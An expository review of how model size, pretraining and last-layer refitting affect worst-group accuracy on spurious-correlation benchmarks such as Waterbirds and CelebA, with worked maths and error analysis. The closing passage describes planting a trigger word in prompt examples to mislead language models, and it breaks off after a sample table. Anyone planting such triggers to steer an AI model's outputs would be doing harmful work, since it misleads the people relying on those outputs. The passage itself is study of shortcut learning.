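OpenAI trained CLIP, an image-text model, on a very large collection of web data. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested it in two ways. In the *zero-shot* test, they matched pictures to descriptions with no further training, as Sarridis and co-authors did. In the other, they trained a linear classifier on the model's frozen output, as Mehta and colleagues did. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

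| CLIP model | Waterbirds, zero-shot | Waterbirds, linear classifier | CelebA, zero-shot | CelebA, linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 36.6% | 7.9% | 74.0% | 11.9% |
| ViT-L/14 | 25.7% | 65.9% | 62.1% | 28.3% |

On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on CLIP's ResNet50 scored 62 points lower on the worst group than the one Mehta and colleagues trained on an ImageNet ResNet50, although CLIP was pretrained on far more images. Average accuracy was above 92% in both tests. The two teams used different training settings, and CLIP's ResNet50 is a slightly different network, but the gap is a good reason not to judge a model by how many images it was pretrained on.

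Among the CLIP transformers, worst-group accuracy in the zero-shot Waterbirds test fell from 34.0% for ViT-B/16 to 25.7% for the larger ViT-L/14.

CLIP's frozen output still contained the information about birds. Zhang and Ré trained an *adapter*, a two-layer network that transforms this output, to give similar representations to pictures of the same class that had been classified differently in the zero-shot test. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 83.7% for the ResNet50 and 86.9% for ViT-L/14. As with the retrained final layers, the problem was how the classifier used the features. CLIP's output probably represents the scene as well as the bird, because captions often mention both.

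Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test from the cues that CLIP learns by itself. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they used one CLIP model to find an easy background and a hard one. That model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

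The next comparison is between models with the same network but different pretraining data. LAION400M and LAION2B are web collections of roughly 400 million and 2 billion captioned images, while DataComp1B and DFN2B were filtered for quality.

| Pretraining data | ViT-B/16, hard backgrounds | ViT-B/16, drop from easy | ViT-L/14, hard backgrounds | ViT-L/14, drop from easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION400M | 52.2% | 20.9 | 63.3% | 17.6 |
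| LAION2B | 53.2% | 20.0 | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| DataComp1B | 64.2% | 16.1 | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| DFN2B | 70.6% | 14.4 | 80.6% | 10.2 |

Moving from LAION400M to LAION2B, a dataset with five times as many images of the same kind, raised accuracy on hard backgrounds by 1 point for ViT-B/16 and 3 points for ViT-L/14. These gains may be overstated because the hard backgrounds were chosen using a model trained on LAION400M, which puts other LAION400M models at a disadvantage. DataComp1B has fewer images than LAION2B, but training on it raised accuracy by a further 11 points for ViT-B/16 and 14 points for ViT-L/14. Some of that may come from differences in how the developers trained the models.

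Using a larger network helped more than training on five times as much data. Among models pretrained on LAION2B, accuracy on hard backgrounds rose from 53.2% for ViT-B/16 to 77.0% for the largest ViT, and the drop from easy to hard backgrounds shrank from 20.0 to 10.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust.

The smaller network misclassified 26.8% of the photographs with easy backgrounds and 46.8% of those with hard ones, while the largest misclassified 12.4% and 23.0%. The error rate roughly halved in both groups, so it remained nearly twice as high on hard backgrounds as on easy ones. The largest network is better at recognising animals, but there is little sign that it depends less on the background.

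The number of possible answers may also help explain why Sarridis and co-authors found that larger image-text models did no better on the worst group when the data stayed the same. Their tests had few possible answers, while in the animal test the model must choose among 1,000 categories, so better recognition has much more room to help.

### When the pretraining data contain the test

A pretrained model may also do well because its training data included the test images. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier research found that CLIP's training data contained several older benchmarks meant to test how models handle unfamiliar images. High scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence of robustness.

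The same could apply to Waterbirds. The network would not have seen its composite pictures before, but might recognise a bird from the original photograph. Neither Ghosal and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues report checking for such overlap, so how much of their gains it explains is unknown.

Pretraining data probably shares categories with the test benchmark more often than it shares images. ImageNet contains many kinds of bird, so a network pretrained on it has already been trained on the distinction that Waterbirds tests. That is a legitimate way to do well, but the gain may not carry over to tasks whose core feature is missing from the pretraining labels. Extra pretraining data helped much less in the grey-hair results, which is consistent with this, but the weaker cue and higher starting scores could also explain the smaller gain. Removing the birds from ImageNet-21k, pretraining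 again and repeating the Waterbirds test would show whether the gain there depends on category overlap.

Wang and colleagues used the most recent iNaturalist photographs of each species, which makes it less likely that older models were trained on them, although the species names still come from ImageNet's list. Models trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy on the hard backgrounds than CLIP models, which suggests that CLIP learned these background cues from web data. But the researchers chose the backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them, so the comparison favours models other than CLIP.

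Cues from pretraining can also survive fine-tuning. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes BEE, a method that looks for these cues by comparing a classifier's weights with the model's representations of words, which lie in the same space. If the weights for a class point towards an unrelated word, the classifier has probably learned a misleading cue. BEE needs no examples that contradict the cue, so it can find cues that worst-group accuracy would not reveal. The cues it found persisted after researchers fine-tuned the whole network. They also caused errors in other recent models, lowering accuracy on the ImageNet classes tested by up to 95%.

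## How much depends on the method of fine-tuning?

A network may label a mallard in a forest as a landbird for either of two reasons. Its *features*, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the photograph, may contain too little information about the bird. Or the features may describe the bird well enough, but the final layer, which combines them into an answer, gives too much weight to the forest. The difference matters for model size because a larger pretrained model mainly offers better features, and a badly weighted final layer can keep them from improving accuracy.

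On the standard benchmarks, the fault lies mostly in the final layer, and a few hundred well-chosen examples can repair most of it.

### Are the core features missing?

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021), in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation*, asked whether the 2020 results meant developers had to train large models differently. They trained networks with standard ERM and then corrected them in one of two ways. The first froze the features and trained a new final layer, for instance on data with fewer examples from the large groups. The second kept the final layer but changed the score threshold at which the network switches from one label to the other, using a separate threshold for each value of the spurious attribute. Thresholds can work because the network's scores for a rare group were off by a fairly consistent amount.

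Both corrections were competitive with methods that change the training. Menon and colleagues found that larger models could do better on the worst group when a correction was applied. But the developer must know the background of every new photograph to pick the right threshold.

In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, the fault was almost certainly in the final layer, because Sagawa and colleagues trained only that layer. Better evidence on networks trained in full comes from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on ordinary pictures and on birds against a plain grey background.

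| Training birds on their usual background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary pictures | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the bottom row was trained without any images of waterbirds on land, and it did very badly on them. But without the misleading background, it recognised birds about as well as the network trained on balanced data. The exceptions in the training set seem to have affected how much the network relied on its bird features more than whether it learned them.

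ImageNet pretraining probably supplied many of those features, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial images. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half, which determined the label, showed something harder to recognize: another digit, a piece of clothing, or a car or truck. When the top half always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new classifier trained on the same features could still identify the digits and clothing accurately, but it could not reliably identify cars and trucks unless the training data contained some exceptions. So a network can fail to learn the core features, but in these experiments that happened only when the top half predicted the label perfectly and the bottom half was much harder to recognize.

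### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this into a method called *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train the whole network on the full training set with ERM, ignoring the groups.
2. Freeze the network and discard its final layer.
3. Take held-out examples with group labels. Keep all of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features of these examples, with a penalty that sets unhelpful weights to zero.
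5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random draws and average the weights.

CelebA's validation data contain 182 blond men, so each balanced set has 728 faces, fewer than the 2,048 features of a ResNet50. Without a penalty, many different settings of the new layer's weights could fit all 728 faces.

| Benchmark | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
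|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (overlapping groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, reached 91.4%, 88.9%, 77.7% and 69.9% on the same four benchmarks. Refitting roughly matches it everywhere except MultiNLI. Refitting has a slight advantage in this comparison because it trains the new layer on the validation data, while group DRO uses those data only to choose settings.

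### A worked example with two features

Suppose a network reduces each photograph to two numbers. The bird feature *b* is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, plus random noise with a variance of 0.4. The background feature *a* is exactly 1 for water and −1 for land. Both kinds of bird are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training photographs. The final layer computes $s = w_b b + w_a a$ and predicts "waterbird" when *s* is positive.

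With plenty of data, logistic regression settles on

$$w_b = \frac{2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad w_a = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where σ² is the noise variance and *p* is the share of photographs in which the background matches the bird. Here $w_b$ is 5 and $w_a$ is ln 19, or about 2.94. A waterbird on land with a bird feature of 0.5 gets a score of 2.5 − 2.94 = −0.44, so the network calls it a landbird. It gets such birds right only when *b* is above 0.59, which happens 74.2% of the time.

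If the layer is refit on photographs in which each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, the background no longer predicts the label, so *p* is 0.5 and $w_a$ is ln 1 = 0. The weight on the bird feature stays at 5. The same waterbird now scores 2.5, and accuracy is 94.3% in every group. Average accuracy on the original mix of photographs falls from 98.1% to 94.3%, because the layer has stopped using a cue that is right 95% of the time.

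These numbers are close to the real Waterbirds results only because the noise variance of 0.4 was chosen to match them. The threshold correction of Menon and colleagues has the same effect here. A threshold of 2.94 on water and −2.94 on land cancels the background term exactly.

A better network would have a less noisy bird feature:

| Noise variance of the bird feature | Worst-group accuracy before refitting | Worst-group accuracy after refitting |
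|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 31.8% | 84.1% |
| 0.4 | 74.2% | 94.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.3% | 98.7% |

Better features help the worst group even without refitting, since the weight on the bird rises from 2 to 10 down the table while the weight on the background stays at 2.94. A pretrained network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds could therefore improve with size, as it did for Pham and colleagues, even if its weight on the background didn't change.

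The example leaves out memorisation. A real network's features probably look much cleaner for the photographs it has fitted in training than for new ones, so a layer fitted to those training features would get the wrong weights. This may be why Kirichenko and colleagues did much better when they refitted on held-out examples than on the training set.

### Which networks have the best features?

Worst-group accuracy after refitting the final layer measures how much information a network's features contain about the core feature, however poorly the original layer used them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses this measure to compare training methods and architectures.

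On Waterbirds, a ResNet50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After refitting the final layer, the scores were 91.1% and 90.0%, so group DRO's 22-point lead came from that layer. Across all the datasets and training methods, no method's features beat ERM's by more than 1 or 2 points.

Early stopping gave similar results. It raised the worst-group accuracy of reweighted networks on several datasets, but once the networks were refitted, the stopping point made little difference. Long training seems to shift weight towards the spurious cue without erasing what the network has learned about the core feature.

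A penalty on large weights also acted mostly on the final layer. On CelebA, a ResNet50 trained without the penalty had worst-group accuracy about 5 points below the best alternative, but it was the best of all after its final layer was refitted. In 2020, a strong penalty allowed large reweighted models to recover. A developer who plans to refit the final layer may not need one.

The choice of network, on the other hand, changed the features a lot. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, 40 on satellite photographs and 40 on chest X-rays. On every dataset except the X-rays, worst-group accuracy after refitting rose almost linearly with average accuracy, and vision transformers and convolutional networks followed the same trend. The networks differed in architecture and pretraining as well as size, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters.

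Much of this was not visible before refitting. Many of the networks had a worst-group accuracy of about 20% on Waterbirds, whatever their average accuracy. On CelebA, a ResNet101 had the highest worst-group accuracy, 51%, although a much larger ConvNeXt had a higher average accuracy (96.2%, against 95.45% for the ResNet101). The features of Pham and colleagues' networks might therefore have improved with size even though the CelebA curves were flat.

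The same problem affects the choice of when to stop training. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) save several versions of a network during training, refit the final layer of each and only then choose one. A version with low worst-group accuracy before refitting can be the best afterwards. The full method, which also changes how the features are trained, averaged 87.0% worst-group accuracy over three benchmarks, compared with 83.9% for other methods using the same group labels. Most of the other methods' scores came from earlier publications with different training setups, so the 3-point gain is uncertain.

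### Freezing the features or fine-tuning them

A *linear probe* trains only a linear classifier on frozen pretrained features. With a frozen ImageNet ResNet50, Mehta and colleagues got 69.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by training the classifier on the skewed training set, and Izmailov and colleagues got 88.2% by training it on balanced held-out images. Fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds before refitting the classifier raised worst-group accuracy to 92.9%. Even allowing for differences between the laboratories, balancing the classifier's training data mattered far more than fine-tuning the features.

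Fine-tuning added almost nothing on Waterbirds for a stronger network, a ConvNeXt Large pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which reached 94.0% with frozen features and 94.3% after fine-tuning. Izmailov and colleagues point out that ImageNet-21k includes many of the same kinds of bird, and advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. On CelebA, the satellite photographs and the X-rays, fine-tuning improved the features of every network they tried. The best frozen network on CelebA scored 88.3%, and the best fine-tuned one scored 92.2%.

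Fine-tuning can also damage features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, explain this with a two-layer linear model, in which a matrix *B* computes the features and a vector *v* is the final layer. For an input *x* with target *y*, the gradient of the squared loss with respect to *B* is proportional to

$$(v \cdot Bx - y)\, v\, x^{\top}$$

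At the start of fine-tuning, *v* is random, so the error in brackets is large and *B* changes a lot, but only along directions that appear in the training inputs. The final layer adapts to the features that changed, so it no longer matches the features for unfamiliar inputs, which did not change. Fitting the final layer first makes the initial error small, so the features change much less when full fine-tuning begins.

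Kumar and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on ten datasets that include test images from a different distribution than the training images. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate than a linear probe on images from the training distribution and 7 points less accurate on the shifted images. Training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning the whole model was more accurate than full fine-tuning alone, by 1 point on images from the training distribution and 10 points on the shifted images.

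Those are average accuracies, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen to a rare group. The Waterbirds training set does contain a few waterbirds on land, and fine-tuning on it improved the ResNet50's features. Refitting the final layer after fine-tuning would also repair some of the mismatch, because the new layer is fitted to the updated features. Probing first is therefore probably most useful to a developer who has no balanced data for refitting.

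*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes each large weight matrix and learns a small correction to it, the product of two narrow matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 12,288 trainable parameters instead of 589,824. That leaves less capacity to memorise exceptions, which could help or hurt rare groups, depending on whether the core feature needs adapting.

*On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on image networks and on language models of about 7 billion parameters, across groups defined by attributes such as gender, race and religion. LoRA made the differences between groups worse in some cases, but not consistently, and it was often as fair as full fine-tuning or fairer. The groups did not always involve a misleading cue, so the result is weak evidence about benchmarks like Waterbirds.

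### Where refitting falls short

Refitting the last layer can only use features that reach it. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard core attributes before that layer. They fit the new classifier to selected features from every layer and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. Their argument agrees with Tsoy and Konstantinov's finding that deep layers contributed to errors mostly by forgetting core features.

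Refitting only the final layer has the same limit when the aim is to change an ImageNet network's preference for texture over shape. Kirichenko and colleagues used images in which the two conflict, such as an object of one class with the surface of another. A standard ResNet50 followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its final layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images gave 81.4%. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with refitting and to 60.3% with full training.

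Refitting also needs suitable data. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) reports large gains even when only a small proportion of the retraining data came from the worst group, with group labels needed only for choosing settings. This is compatible with Hill and colleagues' finding that the retraining data must be better balanced than the training set, since even a small proportion may be larger than the training set's. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) note that many last-layer methods are also sensitive to wrong labels, and propose a correction.

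Holstege and colleagues also combined whitening, which needs no group labels, with deep feature reweighting. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. Their Waterbirds validation set was unusually skewed, with only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced draw had only 52 images to train a layer with 2,048 inputs. Whitening probably helped there because many sets of weights fit so little data perfectly, and the scale of the features affects which set training finds.

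Whitening would not change the predictions in the worked example. The background gets its weight because it predicts the correct label 95% of the time, and unpenalised logistic regression on data that it cannot fit perfectly makes the same predictions however the features are scaled. So whitening can correct for a cue that is too prominent, but it can't replace balanced data when the cue also reliably predicts the training labels.

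### Which method keeps the gains from a larger model?

Only some of these methods have results for more than one size of network.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy as networks grow |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on skewed data | Little change on Waterbirds (Mehta and colleagues) |
| Full fine-tuning with balanced classes | Generally rises, if the balancing method suits the dataset (LaBonte and colleagues) |
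| Full fine-tuning with ERM | Rises on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, flat on CelebA (Pham and colleagues) |
| Full fine-tuning, then refitting on balanced groups | Can rise (Menon and colleagues); rises with average accuracy (Izmailov and colleagues) |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | No series of sizes |
| Early stopping | No series of sizes |
| LoRA | No series of sizes |

Full fine-tuning followed by refitting on group-balanced data has the best support. With this method, a ResNet50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, while a ConvNeXt Large, pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet-1k, reached 97.2% and 92.2%. The larger network made about 60% fewer worst-group errors on Waterbirds and a third fewer on CelebA, where size had made no difference under ERM.

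Those gains combine the effects of a larger network, a newer architecture and more pretraining data, and no study here separates these effects after refitting. The ResNet series from 18 to 152 layers would be a good place to start separating them, because all its members can have the same pretraining. The evidence is also limited outside ordinary photographs. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy by only 8.8 points on MultiNLI, compared with 41.4 on CelebA. On chest X-rays, the task closest to real clinical use, Izmailov and colleagues found that refitting often gave no improvement.

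## Are the differences between model sizes larger than the measurement error?

The largest reported gains are larger than the measurement error, but many of the smaller ones are not. Worst-group accuracy is noisier than average accuracy because it depends on the few test examples in one rare group. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on how researchers tune each network.

### How many test examples does the worst group have?

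CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, so getting one more of them right adds more than half a point to worst-group accuracy. If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* test examples right, the standard error of that score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar examples. The table gives the standard errors calculated from the test-set counts that LaBonte and colleagues list.

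| Benchmark | Smallest test group | Examples | Standard error at 50% accuracy | Standard error at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond men | 180 | 3.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 642 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points |
| MultiNLI | Entailments with a negation word | 886 | 1.7 points | 1.3 points |
| CivilComments (four groups) | Toxic comments with no identity mentioned | 6,455 | 0.6 points | 0.5 points |

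A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so a score of 50% on CelebA has an interval of about 43% to 57%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes that the examples are unrelated and CelebA has many photographs of the same people.

The difference between two networks' worst-group accuracies has a standard error of $\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$ if their errors are independent. For the ResNet18 and ResNet152 that Pham and colleagues compared on Waterbirds, this is about 2.7 points. The gain was at least 11 points even on the less favourable reading of their 18.39% figure, so it is far too large to be sampling error. The gains of up to 12 and 40 points in the class-balanced experiments are also too large. But a difference of two or three points between neighbouring sizes could easily be noise on any benchmark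 except CivilComments.

Flat curves are harder to interpret. When two networks each score about 58% on CelebA's blond men, the difference between their scores has a 95% margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, so accuracy could have risen or fallen by several points even where the curve is flat. Pham and colleagues reduce this problem by reshuffling the test sets, so that each one contains different blond men.

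Researchers can also get a smaller error from the same photographs, because both networks classify the same 180 men. Suppose that the larger network alone is right about 20 of them, the smaller alone is right about 10, and they agree on the rest. The larger network is ahead by 5.6 points. With *b* = 20 and *c* = 10, the standard error of that difference is

$$\frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

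or 3.0 points, compared with about 4.8 if the two networks had been tested on different men. The gain is still less than two standard errors.

### Repeated training runs

Training also adds noise, because each run of the same network orders the examples differently and ends with different weights. Idrissi and colleagues ran every setting five times. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet50 trained with ERM had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs. The standard deviation was 7.7 points for Just Train Twice, a method that trains a second model with extra copies of the examples the first one got wrong.

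LaBonte and colleagues averaged three runs at each model size. If those runs varied this much on CelebA, the 95% interval for each average would be about ±9 points. With five runs it would be ±4.6 points, and with eleven, ±2.5.

More training runs do not increase the number of blond men in the test set. If every run misclassifies the same difficult photographs, the average over a hundred runs still depends on which photographs happened to be in the test set. The error bars of LaBonte and colleagues leave out this source of error because they show the standard deviation over runs on a fixed test set, while the intervals of Pham and colleagues include it because they come from reshuffled data.

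### Why the minimum is biased downwards

Suppose that a classifier is truly 80% accurate on each of four groups, with 180 test examples in each. Its measured accuracies will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 3 points, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. On average that will be about 76.9%, although no group is worse than 80%. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \widehat{\text{Acc}}_g\Big] \le \min_g \mathbb{E}\Big[\widehat{\text{Acc}}_g\Big]$$

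where the hat marks a measured accuracy.

The bias is close to zero when one group is far behind the others, because that group then has the lowest measured accuracy every time. It grows as the groups' accuracies get closer. If a small network does very badly on blond men and a larger one is equally accurate on blond men and blond women, the bias affects only the larger network and makes its improvement look smaller than it is. With CelebA's test counts and an accuracy of 80% on both groups, the bias lowers the larger network's measured worst-group accuracy by about 1.2 points.

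The order of averaging matters too. Suppose a network scores 70% on blond men and 80% on blond women in one run, and 82% and 74% in the next. The average of the two worst-group accuracies is 72%. Averaging each group over the runs first gives 76% for men and 77% for women, so the worst-group accuracy is 76%. Results from papers that average in different orders can't be compared exactly.

### Tuning can create or hide a trend

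Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each of seven training methods on each benchmark. They picked the best combination and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on held-out data with group labels. The table shows four of the methods, with standard deviations over five runs.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
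| Drawing rare classes more often | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 | 68.0 ± 1.9 | 67.5 ± 0.6 |
| Subsampling to equal groups | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

Simple methods did nearly as well as complicated ones. Subsampling was 1.7 points behind group DRO on average and took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Among methods that train with group labels, the only statistically significant difference was group DRO's lead on MultiNLI.

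The ERM row matters most for model size. A well-tuned ResNet50 reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, while the ERM baseline of Pham and colleagues reached 39.47%. This 46-point difference is more than twice the gain Pham and colleagues found from using a larger network. Idrissi and colleagues tuned only one size of image network and one size of BERT, so their results don't show whether tuning helps large networks more than small ones. If it helps them by different amounts, a trend measured on untuned networks could be in the wrong direction.

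Researchers can choose settings for a series of model sizes in three ways, each of which can distort the trend. Tuning every size with group labels is the fairest but takes the most compute. With 50 combinations of settings and five runs each, six sizes would take 1,500 training runs for one method on one dataset, and researchers may be tempted to search less for the largest networks. The choice also depends partly on luck, because the held-out data contain only 182 blond men in CelebA and 133 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds. If 50 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the one with the best score would appear 6 or 7 points better than it really was on CelebA.

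The second way is to pick settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this cut the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 73.5% to 57.9%. A setting that makes a network rely on gender in CelebA can raise average accuracy, so this method may well choose it. If larger networks are better at exploiting the cue, the drop in worst-group accuracy could grow with size, but nobody seems to have measured this.

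Pham and colleagues used the same settings at every size, as did LaBonte and colleagues. This could distort a trend, because worst-group accuracy varies with the settings. In the tuning results, the five best settings for ERM on Waterbirds gave worst-group accuracies from 79.4% to 85.6%. When the rare class was drawn more often on CivilComments, the five best gave 52.6% to 68.3%. The best time to stop training on Waterbirds was after about 257 passes through the data for ERM, but after 3 when rare groups were drawn more often. If the best stopping time also varies with network size, a fixed 100 passes will suit some sizes better than others.

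Subsampling to equal groups was much less sensitive to tuning. When Idrissi and colleagues considered only runs with a weak weight penalty and no early stopping, subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy, compared with 9.4 for ERM and 12 for drawing rare groups more often. The 2020 finding that larger networks do better with subsampling is therefore less likely to depend on tuning than the finding that they do worse with reweighting.

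### Faults in the benchmarks

Some Waterbirds labels are wrong, as LaBonte and colleagues acknowledge, but they use the uncorrected version because most other researchers do. If 5% of a group's test labels were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would score 95%, and every difference between two classifiers would shrink by a tenth. One ConvNeXt reached 97.2% in all four groups, which suggests that random errors affect no more than about 3% of any group. If the errors follow a pattern, such as a whole species in the wrong class, a network could learn them, so the ConvNeXt's accuracy doesn't rule them out. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that CelebA's labels are also inconsistent and sometimes inaccurate. Nine wrong labels among its 180 blond men would lower a perfect classifier's accuracy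 on that group by five points.

CivilComments has two versions, one with four groups and one with a larger number of overlapping groups, and it isn't always easy to tell which one a paper used. The 77.6% that LaBonte and colleagues reached on four groups can't be compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and co-authors reached on the overlapping ones, partly because the expected minimum is lower with more groups. LaBonte and colleagues list Idrissi and colleagues among the users of the four-group version, but Idrissi and colleagues say that they used it to train group DRO, which leaves some doubt about the groups they scored.

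MultiNLI counts only four words as negation, and Idrissi and colleagues kept this list to keep their results comparable with earlier ones. A sentence containing "not" but none of the four words counts as having no negation, so some examples are in the wrong group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that such noise in the attribute labels makes it harder to measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation.

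A group can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the cue. The birds in Waterbirds were pasted onto their backgrounds, so waterbirds on land should look much like waterbirds on water. In CelebA, blond men may differ from blond women in the length and shade of their hair as well as in gender. A larger network that is better at recognising short blond hair would have higher worst-group accuracy even if it relied on gender just as much. Training each size on group-balanced data as well would help to separate difficulty from reliance on the cue, since a gap that remained after balancing would probably reflect difficulty.

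*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* proposes three tests for a benchmark. Models trained with ERM should show gaps between groups, different methods should get different scores, and similar benchmarks should rank methods the same way. The tuned results may fail the second test, because most of the seven methods were statistically tied. Waterbirds and CelebA also give different results on whether size helps under ERM. This fails the third test only if the two benchmarks measure the same thing, and they may not, because the cue is a pasted background in Waterbirds and a person's gender in CelebA.

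### What survives replication?

Few researchers have tried to replicate the effects of size. LaBonte and colleagues reran the ResNets, and *the effects of scale on worst-group performance*, a set of unreviewed student notes, reports a weak trend on Waterbirds and none on CelebA.

Delzer and Bender's study is more careful, but it compares ways of correcting a biased network, not network sizes. They trained a ResNet18 from scratch on each of several small datasets, most with 800 training images and only eight in each minority group. The results strongly support the finding that networks trained with ERM often fitted every training image and still did badly on new images from the minority groups. Their worst-group accuracy was 38.2% and 40.6% on two versions of the blond-hair task, and below 10% on several other datasets.

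The corrections held up less well on those two versions. Refitting the final layer changed worst-group accuracy by −2.4 and +1.2 points, and group DRO added 1.2 and 2.4 points. The test set had only 165 blond men, so the standard error of each score is about 3.8 points and none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. By contrast, Kirichenko et al. gained 41 points on CelebA by refitting the final layer.

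This is not a direct contradiction, since Delzer and Bender made the task much harder by refitting the layer on 32 training images that the network had usually already fitted, instead of on held-out images. On photographs of ovarian follicles, where refitting used 93 images per group, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. But that test set has only about 150 images, and four of the other corrections had the same worst-group accuracy, 66.7%, as one would expect when the worst group is tiny.

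Their most useful result for studies of size concerns model selection. The validation sets had two images in each minority group, so a group's validation accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network with a true accuracy of 40% would get both images right, and score 100%, 16% of the time. On one version of the blond-hair task, the settings that did best in validation did not do best on the test set. The method that performed best most often creates altered copies of the training images and needs no group labels. However, Bender helped develop it, and a second network trained on unbiased data checked its copies.

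### What a convincing size study would need

- **Matched tuning at each size.** Every network should get the same number of trials and the same held-out data, with results for choosing settings both with and without group labels.
- **Enough runs.** With the variation that Idrissi and colleagues found on CelebA, about ten runs per size would bring the margin for each average below 3 points. The error from the test set should be reported separately.
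- **A stated interpolation status.** Training accuracy for each group at each size would show which networks have fitted all their data, which is when reweighting stopped working in 2020.
- **A larger worst group.** An 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two networks that score about 60% takes roughly 1,500 test examples in the worst group if their errors are independent. CelebA has 1,749 blond men in total, so researchers could reach that number by training several times and holding out a different fifth of the data each time.

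## Do larger language models rely more on misleading cues in a prompt?

A language model can pick up a misleading cue without any training on the task. People often specify a task by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights, which is called *in-context learning*. If every positive review in the prompt happens to end with the same word, the prompt has the same flaw as Waterbirds, because a spurious attribute predicts the label as well as the core feature does.

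Several studies from 2022 to 2024 report that larger models follow misleading cues in a prompt more often, but their results support this only for some cues, model families and prompts. In one test across a very wide range of model sizes, medium-sized models relied on the cue most and the largest model mostly ignored it.

### A trigger word in the examples

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, planted the cue themselves. They chose a neutral *trigger*, such as the word "water", and added it to the end of every example with one label. Then they added it to test items with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell. A made-up prompt of this kind could contain these lines:

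| Review | Label |
|---|---|
| A warm and funny film. Water | Positive |
| The plot goes nowhere. | Negative |
| I would happily see it again. Water | Positive |
| Two hours that I want back. | Negative |
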